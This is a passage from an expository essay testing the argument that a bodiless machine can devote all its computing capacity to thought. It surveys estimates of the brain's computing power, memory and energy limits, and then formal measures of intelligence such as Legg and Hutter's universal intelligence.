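# Computing capacity and intelligence: comparing the resources of brains and machines

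## The argument that machines can give all their capacity to one task

According to the full-capacity argument, a digital mind (a mind that runs on a computer) would have an intellectual advantage over a human being because it could devote all its computing capacity to one task. While a person tries to prove a theorem, their brain must also regulate breathing and heartbeat, keep the body upright, move the limbs and interpret signals from the eyes and skin. A computer has no body to control, so it can use all its capacity on the theorem and should do better than a brain with the same capacity.

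The argument comes up in debates about whether artificial intelligence will overtake people, and about how much hardware that would take. It sounds like common sense. But it runs together several claims that could be true or false separately, some about neuroscience and some about computers:

1. The capacity of a brain and the capacity of a machine can go on one scale.
2. Much of the brain's capacity goes on running the body.
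3. What goes on the body is lost to thought.
4. A machine can give all its capacity to one task.
5. More capacity on a task yields more intelligent performance.

If the premises hold, a machine with the same capacity as a brain would be more intelligent than the brain's owner. A machine could also equal a person with less than a brain's capacity, since it would only have to match the part of the brain that thinks.

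If a brain has capacity C and spends a share b of it on the body, (1 − b)C is left for thought. A machine of the same capacity with no body to run has all of C for thought, which is 1/(1 − b) times as much, and a machine with a capacity of only (1 − b)C would match the brain. If b were one half, the machine would have twice the brain's capacity for thought, or could match it with half the hardware. For an advantage of an order of magnitude, a factor of ten, b would have to be nine-tenths. The advantage also depends on the word "all" in the fourth premise. If a machine can use only a share u of its capacity on the task, the ratio becomes u/(1 − b), and the brain has the advantage when u is below 1 − b. For example, a machine that uses 40 per cent of its capacity on the task has less to think with than an equally large brain that keeps half for thought.

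All of this concerns capacity, but the conclusions are about intelligence. The fifth premise has to connect the two, and it is weaker than it looks. It is most plausible as the claim that a bigger version of a machine does better than a smaller version. The conclusions compare different kinds of system, so they also require brains and machines to get about as much thinking out of the same capacity. People who make the argument tend not to state this assumption. Without it, a machine with twice a brain's capacity could still do worse if its method were wasteful.

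### What capacity means

Compute is the amount of calculation that a system can do or has done, expressed as a rate or a total. The full-capacity argument is about rates, since it concerns how much calculation a brain or a machine can do each second while it works. Computer scientists usually measure compute in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two decimal numbers, such as multiplying 3.75 by 1.2, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second.

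Earlier writers, including the roboticist Moravec (1998) in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, count millions of instructions per second (MIPS) instead. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, warns that there is no reliable way to convert between the two units. This is a problem even when comparing one computer with another.

Work is serial when each step has to wait for the one before it, and parallel when many steps can happen at once. Ten cooks can peel a sack of potatoes in about a tenth of the time one cook needs, but they can't roast a chicken any faster. Under Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, n processors speed up a job by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n), where f is the fraction of the job that can run in parallel. If that fraction is nine-tenths, a thousand processors make the job almost ten times as fast, and adding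 more can't take the speedup past ten. Extra processors may still let a machine take on a larger problem in the same time or, as Sotala suggests for a digital mind, follow more trains of thought at once.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which stored data can reach the circuits that calculate. When it is too low, fast processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Delays between processors also waste capacity, and Moravec gave an example in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998). In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot's mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Because the processors had to keep passing data around, he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work out of it, only about twice the 20 MIPS of his desktop workstation. A machine can therefore apply far less capacity to a particular task than it has in theory,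 which already casts some doubt on the fourth premise.

The basic unit of the brain is the neuron, or nerve cell. It receives signals from other neurons, some of which push it to fire and some of which hold it back. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) gives a simplified account in which a neuron fires when the first kind of signal exceeds the second by some threshold. A synapse is the connection through which one neuron influences another, and some synapses have more influence than others. When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse called a spike. It sends either a full spike or none, and after each spike it needs about a millisecond to recover.

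Good also thought the brain probably reuses the same neurons in a great many groupings. If so, there may be no clear line between the neurons that control the body and those used for thinking, and b in the algebra above would be hard to define, let alone measure.

Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation used each time someone runs the finished model. The difference is like that between the months spent learning to drive and a ten-minute drive to the shops. Moravec saw a way for machines to save computation that is unrelated to bodies. A large computer at the factory can do the learning once and copy the results into any number of smaller machines, which can then do more with less computation, whereas each animal has to learn for itself. A comparison of a working brain with a working model therefore leaves out a large amount of the machine's computation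 unless it includes training.

For now, intelligence can be defined as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Sotala uses this definition, following the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Whether anyone can measure that ability across brains and machines is a separate problem, discussed later.

### Where the argument comes from

The five-premise version of the argument is a reconstruction. People make the point informally, for instance in online discussions of how a language model can do so much with far fewer parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) than the brain has synapses. They suggest that the brain may use many of its extra synapses to run the body. The two best-known published lists of machine advantages do not include this point.

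Sotala sorts the advantages into four groups. Digital minds could have better hardware, with faster serial processing, more parallel processing and more memory. They could improve themselves by rewriting their algorithms, designing new mental modules for particular kinds of problem, or removing boredom and fatigue. They could co-operate better by copying themselves, sharing goals completely, communicating without misunderstanding and transferring skills to one another. They might also escape some human handicaps. Sotala's list of these includes shortcuts forced on people by limited computing power, a habit of modelling every mind as if it were human, and beliefs that are more socially useful than accurate, but not the capacity needed to run a body.

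AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* includes a list of ten advantages from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The five for hardware are the speed of the basic components, the speed of communication between them, their number, storage capacity, and a mixed entry covering reliability, lifespan and sensors. The five for software are ease of editing, ease of copying, co-ordination of goals, sharing of memories, and new modules, senses and algorithms. In the mixed hardware entry, Bostrom remarks that a machine might have hardware it can reconfigure as its tasks change, while much of the brain's architecture is fixed from birth or changes slowly. This is the closest he comes to the fourth premise, but it concerns flexibility and would apply even to a brain without a body.

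Another passage by Bostrom bears on the third premise. He writes that seeing takes a massive amount of computation but feels effortless because dedicated machinery does it "without draining our mental energy or conscious attention". If bodily control works the same way, standing does not make a person worse at solving an equation, though the machinery that controls the body still takes up room in the skull. "Lost to thought" could therefore mean that controlling the body competes with thinking from moment to moment, or that some brain tissue would be used for thinking if there were no body to run. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the other.

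The two catalogues can leave the body out because of how they count hardware advantages. Sotala assumes some minimum hardware that gives a digital mind roughly the processing power and memory of a human brain, and counts anything beyond that as the machine's hardware advantage. A machine that only matches the brain therefore has no hardware advantage by this count, whereas the full-capacity argument implies that it already has one. That claim is bolder, but it may matter less in practice, because an owner who can double a machine's hardware gets the same factor of two that the machine would gain if the brain spent half its capacity on the body.

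In a commentary on Sotala's paper for the IEET (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), the legal scholar John Danaher asked what such advantages are supposed to prove. Future artificial intelligences, on the claim he calls the Decisive Advantage Thesis, would have significant, possibly decisive, advantages over people. He finds that two larger arguments rely on this claim. In the argument for an intelligence explosion, machines design better machines, which design still better ones, and this requires machines that beat people at every part of the design work. The argument that unfriendly machines would be a catastrophe requires them to be vastly more powerful than people, since otherwise their bad intentions would be no worse than those of bad people. Danaher reviews three of Sotala's four groups of advantages, leaving out human handicaps, and thinks they make a reasonably powerful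 case. He thinks the case needs more work, though, because the advantages must be of the right kind to produce an explosion or a disaster. He says he isn't sure what point Sotala is making about processing power. By his test, the full-capacity argument contributes rather little, because it offers a fixed multiple and no reason for that multiple to grow.

Turing (1950) reached a similar conclusion, that a smaller machine would do, long before either catalogue. He reported estimates of the brain's storage ranging from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits and favoured the lower values. He believed that higher thinking used "only a very small fraction" of the store and that most of it probably held visual impressions. In the imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Turing would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 digits, a tenth of the lowest estimate,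 to play it well, at least against a blind opponent. In both his reasoning and the full-capacity argument, the machine has to match only the part of the brain used for thought. But Turing was discussing storage, while the later argument concerns calculation, and he set aside visual memory without mentioning bodily control. He gave no evidence for his belief about the fraction.

Moravec comes closer to the third and fourth premises in discussing chess. He estimated that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at 3 million MIPS, compared with his estimate of 100 million MIPS for a whole human brain. Since the two played at nearly the same level, Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30.

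Moravec's figure of 1/30 for Kasparov's efficiency at chess was not measured directly. It is the ratio of two other numbers, one of them a guess about the brain's capacity that Moravec was using the match to support. In the peer commentary, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg argued that this guess might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, which would cut the efficiency to 1/300 or 1/3,000 with no change in how Kasparov played. Moravec also did not attribute the inefficiency to the work of running a body. He wrote of the "strange problems of chess", and a brain might be bad at strange problems even if it had little else to do.

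Deep Blue is also an awkward example for the machine's side of the argument. It gave nearly all its capacity to chess because its special chips could do nothing else, and Moravec put its general-purpose power at only a thousand MIPS. He estimated that a universal computer may use ten or more times the resources of a machine built for one task. That overhead would cancel the machine's advantage even if the brain used nine-tenths of its capacity to run the body.

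Other early writers estimated the brain's capacity without subtracting the part used to run the body. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, based his estimate on all the neurons in the brain. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, based his guess at the cost of an intelligent machine on the neurons of the cerebral cortex alone, the brain's folded outer layer. This doesn't quite leave the body out, because the cortex has sensory and motor areas of its own, as he had noted three years before. Good did see the body as limiting thought in another way, suggesting in a note that the human head may be about as large as it can get before its owner becomes top-heavy. He also expected the "brains" of low-grade robots to sit in the main machines and communicate constantly with the robots' bodies, so some of the machines' capacity would still go to controlling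 limbs.

Artificial intelligence researchers already disagreed about how much smaller than a brain a machine could be. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, thought existing computers were sufficient for human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec had come to doubt this in the early 1970s, when he found that the laboratory's mainframe was far too weak for simple stereoscopic vision in real time. In the peer commentary he called it a "giant mistake" to expect full intelligence from "just skimming off the conscious surface of human thought", because most of what makes people intuitively clever is unconscious and takes enormous amounts of calculation and stored knowledge. If he is right, some of the machinery that looks like overhead contributes to intelligence, and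 a machine built without it to save hardware will be less intelligent than a person.

Moravec also observed there that the users of ordinary computers can do the hard parts of a problem, such as getting data from the physical world, whereas robots must do those parts themselves. This counts against the fourth premise, because a computer with no body to run may be relying on its users' bodies, and the brains that run them, for this work.

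A machine with less capacity than the brain might also be enough for reasons unrelated to the body. Sotala contrasts an upload, a human mind copied into software with all the relevant detail of the brain intact, with an artificial intelligence whose designers may use any algorithm that works. Evolution shaped the brain's methods to the constraints of biology, and a computer may have more efficient ones, so the designed mind might need far less processing power than the copied one. A report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one other bridge exists to learn from. Counting the bricks in the old bridge gives a number that is enough, but the minimum could be much lower, and the count doesn't show by how much. If a machine matched a person with half the brain's capacity, that would therefore be weak evidence that the brain uses the other half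 for the body.

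## How much computing a brain does

The first premise of the full-capacity argument needs a figure for C, the capacity of a brain, in units that also apply to a machine. Carlsmith's (2020) report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, is one of the most detailed attempts to find one. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, such as solving a complex software problem within an hour or reviewing a paper for *Nature* within a week.

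People do this kind of work sitting at a desk, but his main calculation counts all the brain's neurons and synapses, including those that control the body, so it estimates C, not the part left for thought. He used four methods, none of which measures the brain's computing directly.

### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), relies most on the mechanistic method. This method estimates the computing power needed to run a model that reproduces what brain cells do in enough detail to perform the brain's tasks. He assumes that a process inside a cell matters to those tasks only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. Under this assumption, a model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the chemistry.

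The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. If each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. If each spike requires 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The brain's low average firing rate greatly reduces estimates of how much computing it does. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and Bostrom (1998) assumed an average of 100, which is a large part of why he estimated about 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith prefers a lower rate because spikes use energy. Lennie (2003) used the brain's energy supply to estimate an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex, and found that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings from living brains may overstate the rate because they tend to pick up the most active cells.

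The lower estimate of 1 FLOP per spike at a synapse is based on a simple model in which the spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by some amount, which a computer can represent with one addition. The upper estimate of 100 FLOP allows for complications. For instance, the effect of a real spike builds up and fades over some milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar (2010) assigned 40 FLOP to this.

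A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. This might seem a small extra, because there are at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. But a synapse costs something only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second, while the program may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more. The two differences roughly cancel out. Carlsmith compared several standard models of a neuron, relying for two of them on operation counts by Izhikevich (2004):

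| Model of a neuron | Cost per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The simple unit of many artificial neural networks | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 FLOP every millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the electric currents through the cell's membrane | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 |

Learning changes the strength of synapses, and he thinks the computing needed to model this plausibly falls within the same range, partly because many of the changes are slow. He expects the brain's other signals to add little. Some chemicals drift through the tissue and affect whole groups of cells, but slowly and imprecisely. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also seem to process some information. There are only about as many glia as neurons, so they would at most double the total if each took as much computing to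 model as a neuron. He admits that he is relying on an impression that neuroscientists treat spikes and synapses as the main way the brain processes information, and that this view may partly reflect what their instruments can record.

The range also depends on how the program is written, even for the same brain. A model that updated every synapse once a millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even with 1 FLOP per update.

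Nobody can yet check such a model against a working brain. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, no simulation yet behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. A shortage of FLOP/s did not seem to be the main obstacle. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor in which they could observe and alter every part. They found interesting patterns but could not meaningfully explain how the chip processed information. Since these methods fell short on a chip that engineers fully understand, it seems premature to be confident about which details of a neuron matter.

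### How complicated a single neuron is

A neuron receives most of its signals on dendrites, the branches that spread out from the cell body. Signals arriving on the same branch can interact, and a branch can produce its own spikes. The simplest models leave this out and treat dendrites as wires that carry every signal to the cell body, where the signals add up.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that the tree shape of the dendrites limits how much computing this can take. Carlsmith illustrates the idea with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and computing the output takes another 10, for a total of 1,010. If the neuron instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and uses 10 FLOP to compute its own output before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Even if there were as many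 branches as inputs, the total would go up by a factor of about eleven at most.

This works if the model already processes every input at every moment. The main calculation instead counts computation only when a spike arrives. In that kind of model, updating 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron a thousand times a second could raise the total by two or three orders of magnitude.

Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) produced some evidence for a high figure. They trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of one neuron from the cortex. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each to predict the neuron's spikes to the millisecond. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, so most of the difficulty seems to come from those receptors. Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network takes 2 × 10^10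 FLOP/s, and the lead author told him this looked about right. For 10^11 neurons this comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

There are several reasons to doubt that a brain's tasks require this much computing. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their network as an upper bound and think a smaller one may well do the same job. The network imitated another simulation, and nobody knows how closely that simulation matches a living cell. It also predicted voltages and individual spikes very precisely, and the brain's tasks may not require that precision.

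A system can also be hard to predict without being able to do much useful computation. Forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but nobody could use a hurricane as a supercomputer. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed avoiding this problem by testing whether a living neuron can learn to recognise handwritten digits, which a seven-layer network can do. If it could, that would be very strong evidence that simple models of neurons leave out useful computation. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very sceptical that a neuron could learn the task.

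### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method estimates how much computing a brain does without addressing how neurons work. It measures how much computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, chosen because computers can already do that job, and scales that amount up in proportion to the size of the whole brain.

*Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing capacity by scaling up from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries information about edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections ten times a second would take 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000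 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain would need about 100 million MIPS. Moravec used this figure to estimate Kasparov's efficiency at chess.

The weak point in Moravec's estimate is the multiplier he used to scale up from the retina to the brain. He based it on size, but by his own figures the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion compared with 100 million). If he had scaled by neurons instead, his estimate for the brain would have been a hundred times smaller. Carlsmith found that the possible multipliers, which can also be based on mass, synapses or energy use, range from 10^3 to 10^6. Applied to Moravec's figure for the retina, they give 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain.

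The retina also does more than detect edges and movement, such as anticipating where a moving object will be and adapting to changes in the light. Newer neural networks that predict the output of the retina's cells suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith regards this as weak evidence that his main range is too low. He is unsure how the networks would scale up to a full retina, and they may use far more computation than needed. The retina is also more specialised than most of the brain and less able to change with experience.

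He made another estimate from the visual cortex, the region that handles signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, needs 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that rate the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, he had to guess how much of the visual cortex does this kind of sorting and how much more computation the network would need to sort as well as a person. His middle guesses were 1 per cent and a factor of 100. Since the visual cortex has somewhere between 1 and 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, the result is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other guesses give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

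Carlsmith calls these guesses "very made-up". One difficulty is that the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, so there is no obvious way to say what share of it sorts pictures. The same problem applies to estimating what share of the brain runs the body.

### What energy and communication suggest

The limit method starts from the brain's power supply. According to Landauer's principle, a computer must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat when it erases a bit (a single 0 or 1), where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this minimum is roughly 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so a device with the same power supply and temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

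Ordinary arithmetic erases bits because the inputs can't be recovered from the answer. A sum of 5, for example, could come from 2 + 3 or 1 + 4. If each FLOP erased one bit, an ideal computer running on the brain's power could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts the figure at about 10^21 for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers and about 10^19 for the multiplying circuits in current chips.

This would be a strict upper limit on the computing needed to match a brain if the brain worked by ordinary arithmetic, but the brain need not work that way. In theory, a system can carry out very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits, and a digital computer might then need many FLOP to reproduce what the system did with one erasure. Several experts Carlsmith consulted were still quite confident that the true requirement is far below the limit, mainly because the brain's hardware operates nowhere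 near it. A typical spike in the cortex gives off between 10^10 and 10^11 kT of energy. A neuron uses much of its energy to pump ions so that a spike can travel along a fibre, which moves information without computing anything.

Evidence from communication is thinner. How fast a system can move information is a clue to how much it can usefully calculate. Christiano loosely estimated that the brain communicates no better than a V100, a graphics chip that costs about $10,000 and performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts estimated how many connections in the brain carry a signal each second, multiplied that by the ratio of calculation to communication in eight supercomputers, and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not vetted either estimate. The two differ by a factor of at least 100, and both assume that brains balance calculation and communication in about the same way as machines.

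### Enough, needed and performed

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for a computer to match the human brain's performance, given the right software, which could be very difficult to create. He put the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at below 10 per cent. He also denied that any figure is uniquely "equivalent" to the brain. The word could mean the least computing needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, to do them in a brain-like way, or to do them with a system that engineers could realistically build and train, and these amounts could be very different.

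Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives an example that helps to separate them. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, in a few steps. It can also simulate a pocket calculator's chip doing the multiplication, tracking thousands of transistors and wires from moment to moment. The answer is the same, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude more work.

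A scientist who studied a calculator without understanding arithmetic might measure how much computing it takes to simulate its chip. That much would be *enough* to match the calculator, but far less is *needed*, because multiplying directly takes only a few steps. The amount the calculator itself *performed* is a third quantity, which depends on whether one counts a single multiplication or the switching of every transistor.

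Imitating a machine exactly can take far more computing than the machine itself does. The Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz, or 3 million clock ticks per second. Byrnes cites a 2011 account of a programmer who struggled to imitate it perfectly in real time on a computer a thousand times as fast. In the 1990s, less faithful imitations ran the same games on 25-megahertz computers. Anyone who inferred the console's power from the perfect imitation would have overestimated it a thousandfold.

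The mechanistic method estimates how many FLOP/s may be enough for the brain's tasks. It doesn't give the minimum needed or count the brain's operations, because a brain doesn't literally perform FLOP. This matters for the full-capacity argument, which concerns a machine with "the same capacity" as a brain. If that means enough FLOP/s to do everything the brain does, then a machine of that size with the right software would match the brain by definition, and it would have some capacity to spare if it had no body to run. This version of the argument depends mostly on the assumption that the machine has the right software. If "the same capacity" means as many operations as the brain performs, nobody can say how large the machine should be until someone decides what counts as an operation.

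### Lower and higher estimates

Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, thinks 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound for a machine that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He starts with the mechanistic calculation but prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15 and a firing rate near the bottom of the range. This gives 10^13 to 10^14 spikes arriving at synapses per second, and he allows 1 FLOP for each. He would then divide by a large factor, perhaps 100, because programmers who understood the brain's methods could implement them directly without simulating neurons. He supports the size of this factor only with analogies, such as one to a calculator.

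In early 2023 he put the chance at 75 per cent that, several years after researchers learn how to build such a machine, a single gaming computer with a graphics card capable of 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s would be enough to run it at human speed. The median estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus in early 2023 was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than three orders of magnitude higher, for a test of human-level ability that he considers much easier.

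A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that his figure of 10^14 operations is too low for a graphics card, and put the real requirement at about 10^17 FLOP/s. A graphics card reaches its top speed only on dense grids of numbers, but most pairs of neurons in the cortex are not connected, so a card running the brain's network would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. This is a good objection to running a copy of the brain's network on present chips. It is weaker against Byrnes's own proposal, which is to use the brain's methods in whatever form suits the chip, though nobody yet knows whether such a form exists.

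Much higher figures come from work on whole brain emulation, the attempt to make uploads. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing power needed at different levels of detail. Their figures, as Carlsmith reports them, start at 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons and rise to 10^18 for individual spiking neurons, 10^25 for the chemistry inside cells and 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. Most people at a 2007 workshop on emulation expected the necessary level of detail to require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, though they were unlikely to be typical of neuroscientists.

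People disagree partly because they are asking different questions. An emulation has to reproduce a brain, as the simulated chip reproduces the calculator, while Byrnes wants only the equivalent of the calculator's answer. Experts also disagree about where to start. Some start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start with all the biological detail and ask for evidence that any of it can safely be left out. There is so little evidence either way that the starting point largely determines the answer. Carlsmith finds the case for figures below his range stronger than the case for figures above it. He adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is strictly necessary.

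Estimates of how much computing a brain does differ by far more than the body is likely to account for. Byrnes says that brains spend capacity on things an artificial scientist would not need, such as the sense of smell, and guesses that this makes a difference of "a factor of 2 or something". The mechanistic range alone spans a factor of 10,000. Even if bodily control took half the brain, the uncertainty about C would be too large for a comparison of a machine's FLOP/s with a brain's to reveal the effect.

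### Whether FLOP can measure a brain at all

One philosophical objection, if correct, would rule out all these figures. It makes sense to count a computer program's steps because they don't depend on the medium that carries them out. The same program gives the same result on a silicon chip, on mechanical switches or on paper. But what neurons do may depend on their medium. They work with continuously varying voltages, drifting chemicals and membranes whose behaviour changes with temperature, and there may be no list of steps that another device could carry out. If so, it makes no more sense to ask how many FLOP/s a brain performs than to ask how many a stomach performs when it digests a meal.

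The usual reply is that the estimates do not require the brain to perform anything like a FLOP. Carlsmith asks only whether a computer could produce suitable outputs from the same inputs, even if it worked very differently. He leaves aside consciousness and anything else that might involve more than inputs and outputs. The comparison with a stomach fails here because a simulated stomach digests no food, whereas a proof from a simulated mathematician is as good as one from a real mathematician. Carlsmith accepts that the brain may exploit physical processes that digital hardware imitates badly. In that case a computer would need many more FLOP/s to match the brain, but some finite number would still be enough.

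This reply supports the estimates better than it supports the first premise. It puts the brain's *tasks* on the same scale as a computer by measuring how much computation a computer would need to do them. The full-capacity argument also requires the brain to have a stock of capacity that it divides between thought and the body. If FLOP/s measure only the computation needed for imitation, then b, the body's share, is the share of that computation used to imitate bodily control. It could be quite different from the share of neurons or energy that bodily control takes up, because a large piece of tissue might take much less computation to imitate than a small one.

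### Why one number is not enough

A computer also needs enough memory and fast enough access to it, and a shortage of either can matter more than a shortage of FLOP/s. When Izhikevich simulated a network the size of the brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the network's wiring at every step.

Moravec estimated the brain's memory by assuming that each of its 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, which gives 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. This matched his estimate of 100 million MIPS, since computers had long tended to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. The match depends on assuming one byte per synapse, but studies that Carlsmith cites put the information in a synapse at a quarter of a bit to at least 4.7 bits, which would give between about 3 and 60 terabytes.

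Byrnes thinks the brain stores far less. He supposes that about a tenth of the cortex holds the sort of knowledge that large language models also have, such as grammar, vocabulary and general facts. The language model GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and he guesses that it has 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. So a tenth of the cortex would hold about 1 gigabyte, and the whole cortex about 10. As a check, he calculated that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate 10 gigabytes, and he thought even that rate was rather high.

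In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books might fit into about 3 gigabytes, but Peek could also memorise material that is harder to compress, such as phone books. Byrnes conceded that he had confused the useful information in a brain with its capacity to store information. A system that learns may need much more storage than its final knowledge takes up, because it has to keep track of many possibilities, most of which will turn out to be wrong. Moravec's estimate of 100 terabytes of capacity and Byrnes's limit of 100 gigabytes of useful information could therefore both be right.

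A machine's speed depends heavily on how much data it has to read. The memory of the graphics card in Byrnes's forecast can deliver about 10^12 bytes per second to its processing circuits. It could read through 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second, which he thinks is very likely enough for thinking at human speed, especially as people seem to use only a small part of what they know at any moment. It could read through 100 gigabytes ten times a second, although that much would not fit in the card's memory. He did not change his forecast, because he had already allowed for errors of this size. If the machine had to read a byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, a single pass would take 100 seconds, and a card with enough FLOP/s to match a brain would spend nearly all its time waiting for data.

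## What a measure of intelligence can and cannot compare

The full-capacity argument ends with a claim about intelligence, so it needs a scale for intelligence as well as one for capacity. The scale must apply to both people and machines. To support a claim about the size of the machine's advantage, it must also measure how far apart they are as well as rank them. Researchers have tried to base such a scale on success in reaching goals, efficiency of learning, and the tests psychologists give people.

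### Reaching goals

The working definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, is informal. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned it into a formula. They imagine an agent that interacts with an environment in turns. On each turn the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. Rewards take the place of instructions, as food does when a trainer works with an animal, because a machine may not understand language. The agent's intelligence is

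Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, described only by how it acts in each situation.
- μ (mu) is one environment together with its rewards, such as the game of chess with a reward for winning.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect on average in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
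- Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- Υ (upsilon) is the sum, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. This weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 predicts 10. The formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but nobody would call that the intelligent answer. Legg and Hutter want agents that favour simple explanations to do well on average, so they make simple environments count for more.

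The formula does not include hardware, compute or time. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that thinks for a century scores the same as one that makes the same choice in a second. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial program that keeps a table of its observations, actions and the rewards that followed, and usually repeats whatever has worked best. By this measure, a machine is intelligent only if it can apply its capacity to many different tasks.

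Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. A computer can only approach the true value by calculating for longer and longer. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes the measure hard to turn into a practical test.

K also has a problem that better approximations would not solve. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the formula needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes the language. Switching reference machines changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between them. Legg and Hutter expected this change to be small for reasonable machines. But K appears in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

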